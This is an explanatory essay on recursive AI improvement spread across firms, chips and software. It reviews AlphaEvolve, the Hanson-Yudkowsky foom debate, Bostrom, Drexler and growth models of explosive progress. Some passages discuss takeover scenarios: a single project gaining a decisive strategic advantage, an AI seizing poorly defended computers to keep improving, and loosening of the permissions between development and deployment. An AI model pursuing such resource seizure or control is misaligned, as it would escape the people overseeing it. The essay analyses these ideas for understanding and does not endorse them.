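# Recursive improvement of AI across the whole economy rather than in one system

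## What recursive improvement is and where it can happen

Recursive improvement is a process in which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. In its best-known form, an idea from the 1960s, a single machine designs a better machine, which then designs a better one again. The feedback can also pass through other companies. A company that trains AI models buys chips that other companies make, runs software that others wrote, and pays for both with money from customers and investors. AI can speed up the work at any of these points, and the model maker can benefit from the gains made elsewhere. This kind of improvement is distributed across many technologies, firms or AI systems, and no single one carries out the whole process.

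Google already has a chain of this kind. Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a program that searches for better algorithms. Google's Gemini language models write candidate code, automatic tests score it, and the most promising candidates go into the prompts for the next round. One target was a kernel, a small routine that a chip runs repeatedly, which multiplies matrices inside Gemini. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A scheduling rule it found frees, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide for other work.

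Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, describes further steps in this chain. Google has put a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed into the next generation of its own AI chips, and it now offers the tool to other companies. The payments firm Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Substrate, which works on chip manufacturing, used it to make simulations of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, run several times faster. A model helped write faster chip code, which made training and experiments cheaper. Cheaper experiments feed into later models, which other firms use to improve their own products. AI output thus becomes an input to later AI, though a 1% saving in training time is far from a runaway process.

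It is hard to say what the "self" is in this case. The improver was Gemini together with a scoring program, Google's engineers, and the company's chips and data centers, and by 2026 one could add its customers. Salvaggio (2026), a sceptic, argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that today's AI agents are mostly copies of one trained model, and that a closed loop of copies tends to converge on the same ideas, much as a microphone in front of its own speaker produces a howl. He thinks a working loop needs variety from outside. His objection applies to a single closed system and has much less force against a loop that passes through other firms and other people's data.

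### What people mean by the term

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

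In Good's argument, the loop can consist of research agents, people, automatic tests and computing infrastructure, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The argument does not need a program that edits its own code, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The idea of a single system improving itself owes more to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the phrase to his notion of a "seed AI", whose changes to itself increase its capacity to improve, not just its score on some task. A programming system that gets better at building programming systems would qualify, but a chess program that gets better at chess would not.

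Writers have since used the phrase in very different ways. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include a blacksmith's hammer used to forge a better one. At the other extreme, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves it in *When AI builds itself* for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore define four narrower terms to use instead.

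A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Google's kernel meets that definition, as do most technologies. *R&D automatability* means that AI can, by itself, make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Firms might still employ human researchers because of slow AI adoption or legal requirements. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI is enough to speed up AI progress even when outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers or the computing power for training, stop growing. An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense used here, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

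Good moved from something like the second of these to the fourth in one step, and called the result unquestionable. Cunningham and colleagues show why the step can fail. Machines might take over all of AI research, yet each new idea could be harder to find than the last, or some scarce input could limit the whole process. Progress could also begin to sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the work, because their condition for this holds the number of human researchers constant but does not require it to be zero.

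They also roughly estimate how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, acceleration becomes self-sustaining once an extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by 15%. Anthropic's staff estimate that using Claude made them about four times as productive while the company's models rose 16 points. Spread evenly, that is about 9% a point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They also think the gain per point has been rising, which makes 9% a poor guide to the next generation of models.

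The word "explosion" covers two kinds of growth. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. If AI capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), progress still speeds up forever, but the total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. In Ord's analysis, growth can reach infinity on a particular date only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. This is one reason it matters where the loop runs, since a software change can take effect within days and a chip factory takes far longer to build.

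### What goes into better AI

Progress in AI draws on computing power, algorithms, data and researchers. All four have been growing fast, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues.

Labs use computing power to train the models they release, to run the experiments that come before, and increasingly to run AI agents that do research. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Algorithms are the methods for turning computing power into capability, and researchers measure progress in them by how much less computing the same result needs. A common estimate is that the computing needed falls to a third each year, though one estimate that covers the whole process, including the later stages of training, is that it falls to a tenth. Staff at the leading labs grew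 two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Data is the input that outsiders know least about, since labs publish almost nothing on what they spend on it. It may matter more than its place in the models suggests. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what is counted as progress in algorithms is progress in data.

These growth rates do not by themselves establish that AI is improving AI. If algorithms improve threefold in a year in which research effort also triples, the improvement may involve no feedback from AI. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration therefore holds outside inputs constant.

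AI can contribute to each input by proposing new training methods, laying out circuits, producing training data or doing a researcher's work. Cunningham and colleagues call the shortest route the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. A longer route runs through the economy, where more capable models earn revenue that buys more chips.

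Economists describe the strength of such loops with terms such as elasticity and bottleneck. *Elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Google's 23% faster kernel shortened training by 1%, so the elasticity of training speed to kernel speed was a little under 0.05. A *bottleneck* is a scarce input that limits the whole output no matter how abundant the others become. The same figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. If AlphaEvolve had made the kernel instantaneous, about 95% of the training time would have remained, and further work on the kernel would have gained nothing.

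*Diminishing returns*, written as β in growth models, describe how fast further advances get harder as a technology improves. If β is 1, a technology that has become twice as good improves at half the percentage rate for the same research effort. If β is 2, it improves at a quarter of the rate. Economists have found that steady growth takes an ever larger research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so a loop in AI has to be strong enough to offset this growing difficulty. A *spillover* is the benefit that an advance in one field or firm brings to research in another. Klarna's doubled training speed is an example, since the research that made it possible took place at Google. Growth theory covers how these quantities combine into a condition for accelerating growth. Within a single loop, the elasticities multiply, so a low elasticity at any step reduces the strength of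 the whole loop.

### Three meanings of "distributed"

Writers who say that improvement will be distributed can mean that it spreads across technologies, across firms or across AI systems. They often shift between these meanings, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Recursive improvement can be spread across technologies, with advances in software, chips and general research each leading to advances in the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in the rest. AlphaEvolve's circuit links software to hardware in such a network and, once the chip is in use, links hardware back to software.

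Recursive improvement is spread across firms when one company's gains reach others, through sale or imitation, and a rival or customer makes the next round of improvements. The long-running debate over local takeoff centers on whether this spread keeps any one company from pulling far ahead. In a local takeoff, one project with a small share of the world's resources rapidly outgrows everyone else.

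A capability is spread across AI systems when a group of AI agents has it, though no single member does. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. Each would fall short of general intelligence and would pass tasks to whichever other agent had the best skills or tools for them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to superintelligence and adds that a developer may build and direct such a collective, or it may grow unplanned out of a market in which AI services buy from one another.

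Recursive improvement can spread across technologies, sectors, AI systems or firms without spreading across all of them. Google designs models, chips and data centers, so an improvement loop can pass through several technologies within one company. A single company could in principle own every sector that matters. A lab could also run a million agents on its own machines, perhaps working only on software. Or a thousand firms might improve their products independently using agents that all run on the same rented model, so that the improvement would be spread across firms but depend on one set of trained parameters.

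*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) shows how easily the meanings can be confused. It rejects the image of "a single, titanic mind" and argues that the next leap in intelligence will be plural and social, as earlier ones were. It bases this on the claim that reasoning works through the interaction of different perspectives, even within one mind. If that is right, a society of agents in one company's data center would satisfy the argument, so the argument gives no reason to expect that power over AI will be spread among many companies.

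### Why the place matters for alignment and control

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Human control is people's continuing ability to steer, correct or stop AI systems and the institutions that use them. The two can fail separately, since a market of aligned AI systems could still move in a direction that nobody chose or can reverse.

Where improvement happens affects how a flaw would spread. If one lab's models build their successors, the successors could inherit their flaws. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound over generations and become harder to understand. If improvement runs through many agents and firms, a failure can arise from interactions between systems that each passed their own tests. *Distributional AGI Safety* objects that most safety research assumes a single agent from a single institution,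 which fits only the first case.

Where the improvement happens also affects who could intervene. A lab can stop its own training run, and an inspector would know where to go. No one has a comparable way to stop a process that runs through chip makers, rival labs and their customers. But concentrating the improvement in one place also has risks. Cunningham and colleagues note that under fast acceleration, a small technical lead could turn into a large gap in power between firms or states. A loop inside one company might also be the hardest kind for outsiders to check.

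## One project or the whole economy: Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Drexler

In late 2008, before any AI could do research, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on their shared blog about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. They called such a rise "foom", and their posts became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if the rise was quick, one project would probably end up in charge. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described another possibility, in which AI speeds up AI research without any system rewriting itself.

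Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal, including that machine intelligence would make the economy grow far faster than it does today. Early in the debate, Hanson listed the conditions under which the winner of a technology race pulls away. Rivals end up far apart when they start with unequal resources, when one win helps to bring the next, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They stay close when information leaks, when they share standards, and when they buy inputs from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Much of the later debate was about how much difference recursivity makes.

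### Yudkowsky's case for a fast, local rise

Yudkowsky predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would rise, within weeks or even hours, to a level where it could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. Later in the debate he wrote that a rise lasting two years would support the same conclusions.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from how improvement happened in the past. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not improve natural selection. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but with much the same brains as the first farmers had. In each case, the part of the process that produced the improvements stayed almost unchanged, and Yudkowsky called it the protected level. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would have no protected level, so each gain would also make it better at finding the next one.

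He gave this a simple mathematical form. Suppose a fixed improver, working for a time t, brings a technology to the level f(t). If the technology then takes over the improving, the rate of progress depends on the level y it has already reached, so dy/dt = f(y). If f(t) = t, then dy/dt = y, which is compound interest. If f(t) = t², then dy/dt = y², and a system that starts at y = 1 reaches infinity at t = 1. But if f(t) is the logarithm of t, growth is eventually only slightly faster than a straight line, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

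The same recursion can therefore produce explosive improvement or very little. Yudkowsky expected a real system to do clearly one or the other, and compared it to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 new ones but keeps growing at 1.0006. He admitted that these were analogies.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that AI would improve explosively was human evolution. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors' brains, and each step up in intelligence does not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the one before. He also thought that human reasoning has so many visible flaws that an AI could far surpass us just by correcting them. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. His reply is fair, since Yudkowsky's evidence suggests that better minds are possible but gives much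 less indication of how quickly anyone could find them.

The rise can be local as well as fast only if the gains stay with whoever makes them. Yudkowsky thought they would, because AI systems of different designs could not trade what they had learned. If two AIs each formed their own concept of an apple on first seeing one, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. A change to one system's code would be just as hard to trade to another. He also argued that even if AIs did trade improvements freely, people could not install them in their own brains, so humanity would become like a country in which nobody can invest. On this argument, a takeoff spread over thousands of AI systems could leave people behind as surely as one in a single project.

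### Bostrom's single winner

Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows, as the optimization power applied to the system divided by its recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount and quality of the design effort, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first people supply nearly all of the effort. At a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its progress. After that, the effort increases as the system becomes more intelligent, so its intelligence grows faster and faster unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom distinguished fast takeoffs (minutes, hours or days), moderate ones (months or years) and slow ones (decades or centuries), and thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

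Bostrom's argument for a single winner compares the length of the takeoff with the gap between competitors. He looked at how long nations took to match one another's nuclear weapons and rockets, and found gaps of years and sometimes decades. If the runner-up is a year behind and the takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes its takeoff before the runner-up begins. The leader may then have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take control of the world. The result would be a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top. This argument doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's barriers to trade between AI systems, because rivals might be able to copy everything and still be too late.

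The comparison with weapons is weak, though. States built their bombs in secret and with public money. An AI company buys chips from a supplier that also serves its rivals, hires its rivals' former employees, and sells its product to the public, so its lead could be far shorter than a state's.

### Hanson's premises and the replies to them

Hanson thought that machine intelligence would grow the way industry did. In a 2014 response to Bostrom's book, he asked readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who knows only that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry alone and threatens the town with it. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander sums up the view as a chain of inventions, from gears to the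 steam engine to the railroad, each giving people a starting point for the next.

Four premises lie behind this picture, and the replies to them differ a good deal in strength.

**A small project would have to out-innovate the world.** A project that starts with a millionth of the world's capacity needs about twenty more doublings than everyone else to catch up, and everyone else is already trying to innovate. In the debate, Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools by using them on one another, keep the main results to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools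 did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because the tools did not speed up engineering enough to sustain the next round of improvement. This explains why Engelbart's loop failed but leaves open Hanson's question of whether an AI project's loop would be strong enough. Hanson pointed out that dozens of factors usually develop side by side, and several loops form in which one factor speeds up another. The combined result has nearly always been exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

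Yudkowsky's stronger argument was that a project can gain resources without innovating. An AI that had stalled might take over badly defended computers on the internet, or rent a large number of computers, and start improving again. Hanson later accounted for this. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage in which Hanson describes a project that beats the world at some combination of theft and innovation. With that amendment the premise holds, because a small project still has to outdo everyone else at something, and everyone else will be using AI for defense as well as for research.

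**Feedback works almost as well outside the project as inside.** If better software makes it easier to write software, it does so for every company that can get it. Hanson complained that Bostrom's graph of a takeoff showed one project's capability climbing steeply while the rest of civilization's stayed flat, as if nobody shared anything and nobody else made progress.

Yudkowsky responded to this premise by claiming that improvements cannot easily move between AI systems. The facts supported him in 2008, because researchers were working on many incompatible designs. Hanson predicted that the designs would converge, as most technologies do once people learn what works, and that sharing improvements would then become easier.

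AI designs did converge. Most large models now use the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text alike. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written when GPT-4 was new, reviews the debate's predictions one by one and scores this prediction clearly for Hanson. Some readers disputed the score. One pointed out that labs mostly train new models from scratch. Another conceded that averaging two language models' parameters works only if the models began from the same starting point and shared their early training. Others replied that one model can learn from text written by another, and that hobbyists were already training models this way with GPT-4's output.

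Yudkowsky probably deserves more credit than he gets here on the narrow question of whether one AI's internal concepts can be transferred to another. But his reply fails against Hanson's premise, which only requires that gains in one place help people elsewhere, because methods, tools and model outputs have all passed between firms. A lab can still keep a better method secret, and Hanson's only answer to that was his point about revenue.

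**Hanson sees no single place to improve intelligence.** He uses "intelligence" to mean being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialized modules. A system that performs well overall probably needs thousands of good modules, and a much better one needs thousands of improvements. He compared minds to cities. A city works mostly because of many details, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one team design a rival to New York and collect trillions in land value. In his nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he still described intelligence as a large set of tools that are not fully general.

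The passage that Muehlhauser quotes has fifteen such arguments in one paragraph. One is that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites are less definite than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture comes mostly from deep insights, perhaps about ten of them. He also doubted that anyone could build a machine to replace a human in, say, biology research without building something that could learn many other jobs. He compared such specialized intelligence to an economy that could manufacture only toasters.

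Language models have badly weakened Hanson's case on this premise. Developers train one large network to predict text and then adapt it, rather than assembling thousands of purpose-built modules, and the same network translates, writes code and answers medical questions. When a lab improves its training method, performance can rise on many tasks at once, so there is something like a central place to improve intelligence. Hanson had also thought well of Cyc, a project that tries to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand as logical statements, and the *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* retrospective rightly counts this against him.

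Yudkowsky's picture does not fit very well either. He expected the right design to make most of humanity's accumulated knowledge unnecessary. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. But Go is a closed game. Language models are far more general, and they learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written. Yudkowsky therefore underestimated how much content would matter, though the architecture did turn out to be simpler and more general than Hanson expected.

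A company that hides its advances instead of selling them earns no money from them to fund the next round. Yudkowsky answered that a well-designed AI would need little money, because it would need little data and computing power. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996.

So far this reply has failed. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, mostly applied known methods on a larger scale by running them on graphics chips. In the discussion under the retrospective, one commenter said that from 2012 to 2020 algorithms became about 44 times more efficient on one measure, while the computing power used in training runs rose more than 10,000-fold. Another commenter objected that the 44-fold figure overstates general progress in algorithms, which would further weaken Yudkowsky's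 position. Projects that use this much computing power need customers or very rich backers.

Still, the premise is not enough to support Hanson's conclusion, because a company can sell the use of a model without giving the model away. Even UberTool planned to sell some minor patents while keeping its main improvements. A lab can sell access to one model while its own researchers use a better one, and the revenue helps pay for the better model.

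### Drexler's recursive improvement without a self

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that AI research might accelerate dramatically but saw no need for an agent that improves itself. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, a service is a task that an AI system performs for someone, such as translating a text or recognizing an image. If services come to cover almost any task, including developing new services, then together they amount to general intelligence, even if no single system has it.

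AI research consists of tasks such as preparing data, writing code and running tests. If advances in AI make it possible to automate every human task, one after another, AI will also take over the research tasks that people still do. Each task it takes over speeds up the research as a whole, including the work of automating the remaining tasks.

Drexler called this process "asymptotically recursive" because it can approach full automation gradually and have large effects long before reaching it. In 2019 the automated parts were still narrow. For example, programs searched for good training settings or better building blocks for neural networks, while people decided what the programs should search through. He expected such decisions to depend on human insight for some time.

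In this process, the technology base improves, meaning the common stock of tools, components and methods that developers use to build the next system. No program has to rewrite itself. The improvement is distributed across technologies and AI systems, but any number of firms could take part. Drexler wrote that his model is compatible with both strong and weak centralization, and that accelerating progress could concentrate capabilities strongly. The model therefore supports Hanson in rejecting the picture of one self-rewriting machine, but it gives no reason to reject Bostrom's single winner.

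Drexler also wanted to keep the systems that develop AI separate from the systems that people use, an arrangement in which, in his words, "stable systems build stable systems". A translation service may need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, but it does not need the ability to develop AI. Development can happen elsewhere, with far more computing power and with data from many deployed copies. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, where a central developer can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and then send out an improved version.

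The advantage for alignment is that developers can test a finished product at length before deciding whether to release it. They cannot do this with an AI that keeps rewriting itself while it works. Drexler did not think this made AI safe. He warned that services could help people build dangerous agents or strengthen people with bad intentions.

### Will people build agents anyway?

One objection to Drexler is that agents are too useful to leave out. Customers will often prefer an agent that finishes the job to a tool that waits for instructions, and a company that refuses to offer agents may lose business to one that does.

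Drexler partly answered this by saying that his services already include agents, as long as they are stable and have a limited task. He doubted only that anyone needs a general agent that can transform itself without limit. He also argued that competition pushes people to hand over fast, tactical decisions to AI but gives them little reason to hand over strategy, where quality matters more than speed. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Finally, he argued that if somebody built a dangerous agent anyway, the world would already have equally capable services for defense. This last argument depends on somebody having built and deployed those services first.

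By 2023, general agents seemed to him easier to build than he had expected, because language models can act out many kinds of character, including goal-seeking ones. He now thought people would probably develop such agents, but he still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to an equally capable arrangement of limited ones.

The other main objection is that an integrated system may work better than an assembly of services. Yudkowsky made this point with his remark about toasters, eleven years before Drexler's report. If most tasks rely on the same underlying skills, one system that has learned all of them will tend to outperform a collection of specialists. Drexler had expected specialized systems, and he acknowledged in 2023 that language models weakened his case considerably, because they showed that one system could have very broad abilities. He replied that general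 models still end up in limited roles, since developers adapt them with further training and instructions, and that a general model is easier to specialize.

This accurately describes how companies use language models, but it changes the argument for safety. In the original account, a translation service could be harmless partly because nobody had given it any other skills. A translation service built on a general model does have other skills, and only its training, its instructions and the limits on its access keep it to its role.

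In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that the process he described has already begun. One of his examples is automatic differentiation, software that works out how to adjust a neural network during training. Researchers once had to derive those calculations by hand for each type of model, and automating them opened the field to many more people. He writes that removing one such obstacle brings a modest gain, while removing all of them would be a revolution. To the objection that such a collection of tools lacks general intelligence, he replies that AI can also coordinate the tools, so the whole can be general even if none of its parts is.

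The essay deals only briefly with the claim that this varied ecosystem will collapse into a single opaque, immensely powerful agent. A footnote describes that outcome as strongly opposed by "strenuous, intelligent, and (in my view) probably adequate effort". That may be right, but it is a judgment about how hard people will try to prevent the collapse. The way research divides into tasks does not guarantee that they will succeed.

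### How the predictions have fared

The *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* retrospective puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Besides Cyc, it credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI to arrive before brain emulations (computer copies of scanned human brains). Hanson had thought emulations marginally more likely to come first. It credits Hanson with being right about the spread of improvements between projects and the importance of computing power.

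A commenter on the retrospective assigned credit differently, saying that Yudkowsky was right about short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson was right about computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This summary seems better, and events since then have further favored Yudkowsky on timing. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. That estimate looks far too long now that AI does much of the programming at the labs that build it.

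Part of Hanson's reasoning holds up better than his date. He argued that innovation mostly comes in many small steps, with only an occasional large one, and cited the performance of the best locomotives, which has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, seemed to him no bigger a jump than previous ones in computing. Smooth progress is evidence against a sudden leap by one project, but it doesn't support a forecast of centuries, because small steps can follow one another quickly.

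No small, unknown project has built an AI far better than everyone else's. Several large companies have held the lead at different times, with rivals often catching up within months, and all of them have grown by raising money and selling products. This is roughly what we would expect from Hanson's list of conditions in an industry where developers share methods and suppliers and information often leaks. This record also suggests that nuclear weapons are a poor guide to the gaps between AI developers.

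It does not refute Yudkowsky's central prediction, though. He expected the steep rise to begin around the point where an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, so the years before that point are only a weak test of the prediction.

The likely starting position has changed too. Hanson aimed his arguments at a project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. A company that started with a fifth of the world's AI capacity would need only two more doublings than everyone else combined to match them, while a project that started with a millionth would need about twenty. Hanson's premises make a weaker case against such a company, and he said little about that possibility.

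Drexler's separation between developing and using AI has held up in one respect, since labs still train a model, test it and release a fixed version. Google's AlphaEvolve, which found a faster routine for training Gemini, also fits his account quite well. Agents that can plan, write and run code for hours fit it less well. The model a lab sells can also write the training code for its successor, so the two roles no longer require different systems. Only a set of permissions then keeps the roles apart, and a lab that wants faster research has a reason to loosen them.

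## How advances in software, chips and output feed one another

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly by analogy about how strong a feedback loop must be to cause runaway progress, but growth theory offers a way to calculate it. Davidson and colleagues have made the fullest attempt so far, with an innovation-network model that links AI software, computer chips, other research and ordinary economic output. They find that these can drive one another to explosive growth even if none of them could grow explosively alone. Explosive growth is faster than exponential, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

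### One technology

Most feedback loops have little lasting effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office copier. The people who designed later photocopiers presumably used it for their own paperwork, so a feedback loop technically existed, but it fizzled out almost at once.

A simple equation separates the loops that fizzle from the ones that explode. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. With a fixed number of researchers, S improves at the rate

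dS/dt = S^(1−β)

where β measures diminishing returns. Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(−β). If β is positive, growth slows as the software gets better. With β at 0.5, software that starts at 1 takes 0.83 units of time to double and another 1.17 to double again. If β is zero, the growth rate never changes, and growth is exponential. If β is negative, each advance makes the next one easier, the doublings get shorter, and S reaches infinity on a definite date.

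Economists nearly always find a positive β. This was awkward for the growth models of around 1990, in which a fixed number of researchers produced steady growth and a larger number produced faster growth. The number of researchers in rich countries had risen several times over since the Second World War, and growth had not sped up. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that fits this record better. Several recent models of AI progress start from it, as Ord explains:

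dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate or hinder one another's work. A positive β means researchers find the easiest ideas first. Technology can then grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous because it explains growth by research inside the economy but assumes the growing supply of researchers instead of explaining it.

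The standard estimates of β come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Diminishing returns were still modest relative to the progress in chips, whose density doubled about 21 times over the same period while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. Each doubling of density therefore raised the required effort by about a fifth of a doubling, so β for chips is about 0.2. The estimate for the whole economy is 3.1.

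Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for AI software. Cunningham and colleagues get an equivalent figure by comparing the growth rates of algorithms and the effort spent on them, which have both been about threefold a year. At that value, once AI software has doubled, keeping up its growth rate takes twice as much research effort, compared with about 15% more for chips and more than eight times as much for the economy at large.

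If AI does all the research, L becomes computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so better software means more researchers. This raises the exponent on A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. If λ is 1, growth is explosive whenever β is less than 1. AI software has a β of about 1, which puts it very close to that boundary.

Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion of labor, in which AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He suggests treating the model as something like a lower bound, since a developer could also spend research effort on making the AI more capable.

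### Two technologies

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already reduced Good's argument to a single equation of this kind, in which one number decides whether the loop fades or explodes. Davidson and colleagues replaced it with several linked equations. With two technologies, software S and hardware H, these are

dS/dt = S^(1−β_S) · H^(φ_S)

dH/dt = H^(1−β_H) · S^(φ_H)

The spillover φ_S is the percentage by which software research speeds up when hardware gets 1% better, and φ_H is the same for hardware research when software gets better. Growth is explosive if

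β_S · β_H < φ_S · φ_H

so the spillovers, multiplied together, have to outweigh the diminishing returns, multiplied together.

Suppose that both β's are 0.5 and both technologies start at 1. Without spillovers, each technology grows 36-fold in ten units of time, and its growth rate keeps falling. With spillovers of 0.4 in both directions, each grows about a thousandfold in that time, but its growth rate still falls because the product of the spillovers, 0.16, is less than the product of the β's, 0.25. The first doubling takes 0.72 units of time and the tenth takes 1.34. With spillovers of 0.6, the product rises to 0.36 and growth accelerates. The first doubling takes 0.67 units, the tenth takes 0.36, and both technologies reach infinity at the end of the ten units. Neither could do so alone, because its own diminishing returns haven't changed.

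The spillovers do not have to be equal. Spillovers of 0.9 in one direction and 0.3 in the other multiply to 0.27, which is still enough. But if either spillover is zero, there is no loop, however large the other is.

Many sectors create too many loops to check one by one. Davidson and colleagues instead collect all the elasticities in a table, where each entry gives the effect of a 1% improvement in one technology on the pace of progress in another. The table's dominant eigenvalue summarizes it in a single number. There is always some mix of improvements, for example 1% in software and 2% in chips, that raises the pace of progress in those technologies in the same proportions. The eigenvalue is the ratio of the rise in pace to the improvement. If it is above 1, a 1% improvement speeds up progress by more than 1%, so the growth rate goes up. In the example above, the eigenvalue is 0.9 with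 the smaller spillovers and 1.1 with the larger ones.

The idea of an innovation network, in which inventions in one sector build on earlier inventions in others, predates the work on AI. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2021) used patent citations to map these links across many countries. They concluded that a planner who cares about long-term growth should put more research into the sectors at the center of the network. The case for this is weaker in a country that gets much of its knowledge from abroad. Because these spillovers cross company and national borders, the network matters for understanding where improvement happens.

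### AI in chip design

Software once helped improve hardware mostly through better design tools, but AI has now begun to do some of the designing. Google's AlphaChip, an early example, arranges the blocks of circuitry on a chip, and Google has used it for its own AI chips. The team behind it later founded Ricursive, a chip-design startup worth $4 billion after an early funding round, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview of the field. Designing a chip has usually taken 18 to 24 months, and AI is cutting that to less than a year. OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get the design of Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, ready for the factory.

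In September 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an almost entirely AI-designed processor for running AI models in robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and verified the chip in less than two weeks. iFeng's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026) reports that AI models running on Redwood then found ways to improve its timing and low-level software. This is a very small-scale example of the two-technology loop. So far Redwood runs on a reprogrammable test chip, and the figure of 3.4 times the performance per watt of a comparable Nvidia product is a projection for a manufactured version.

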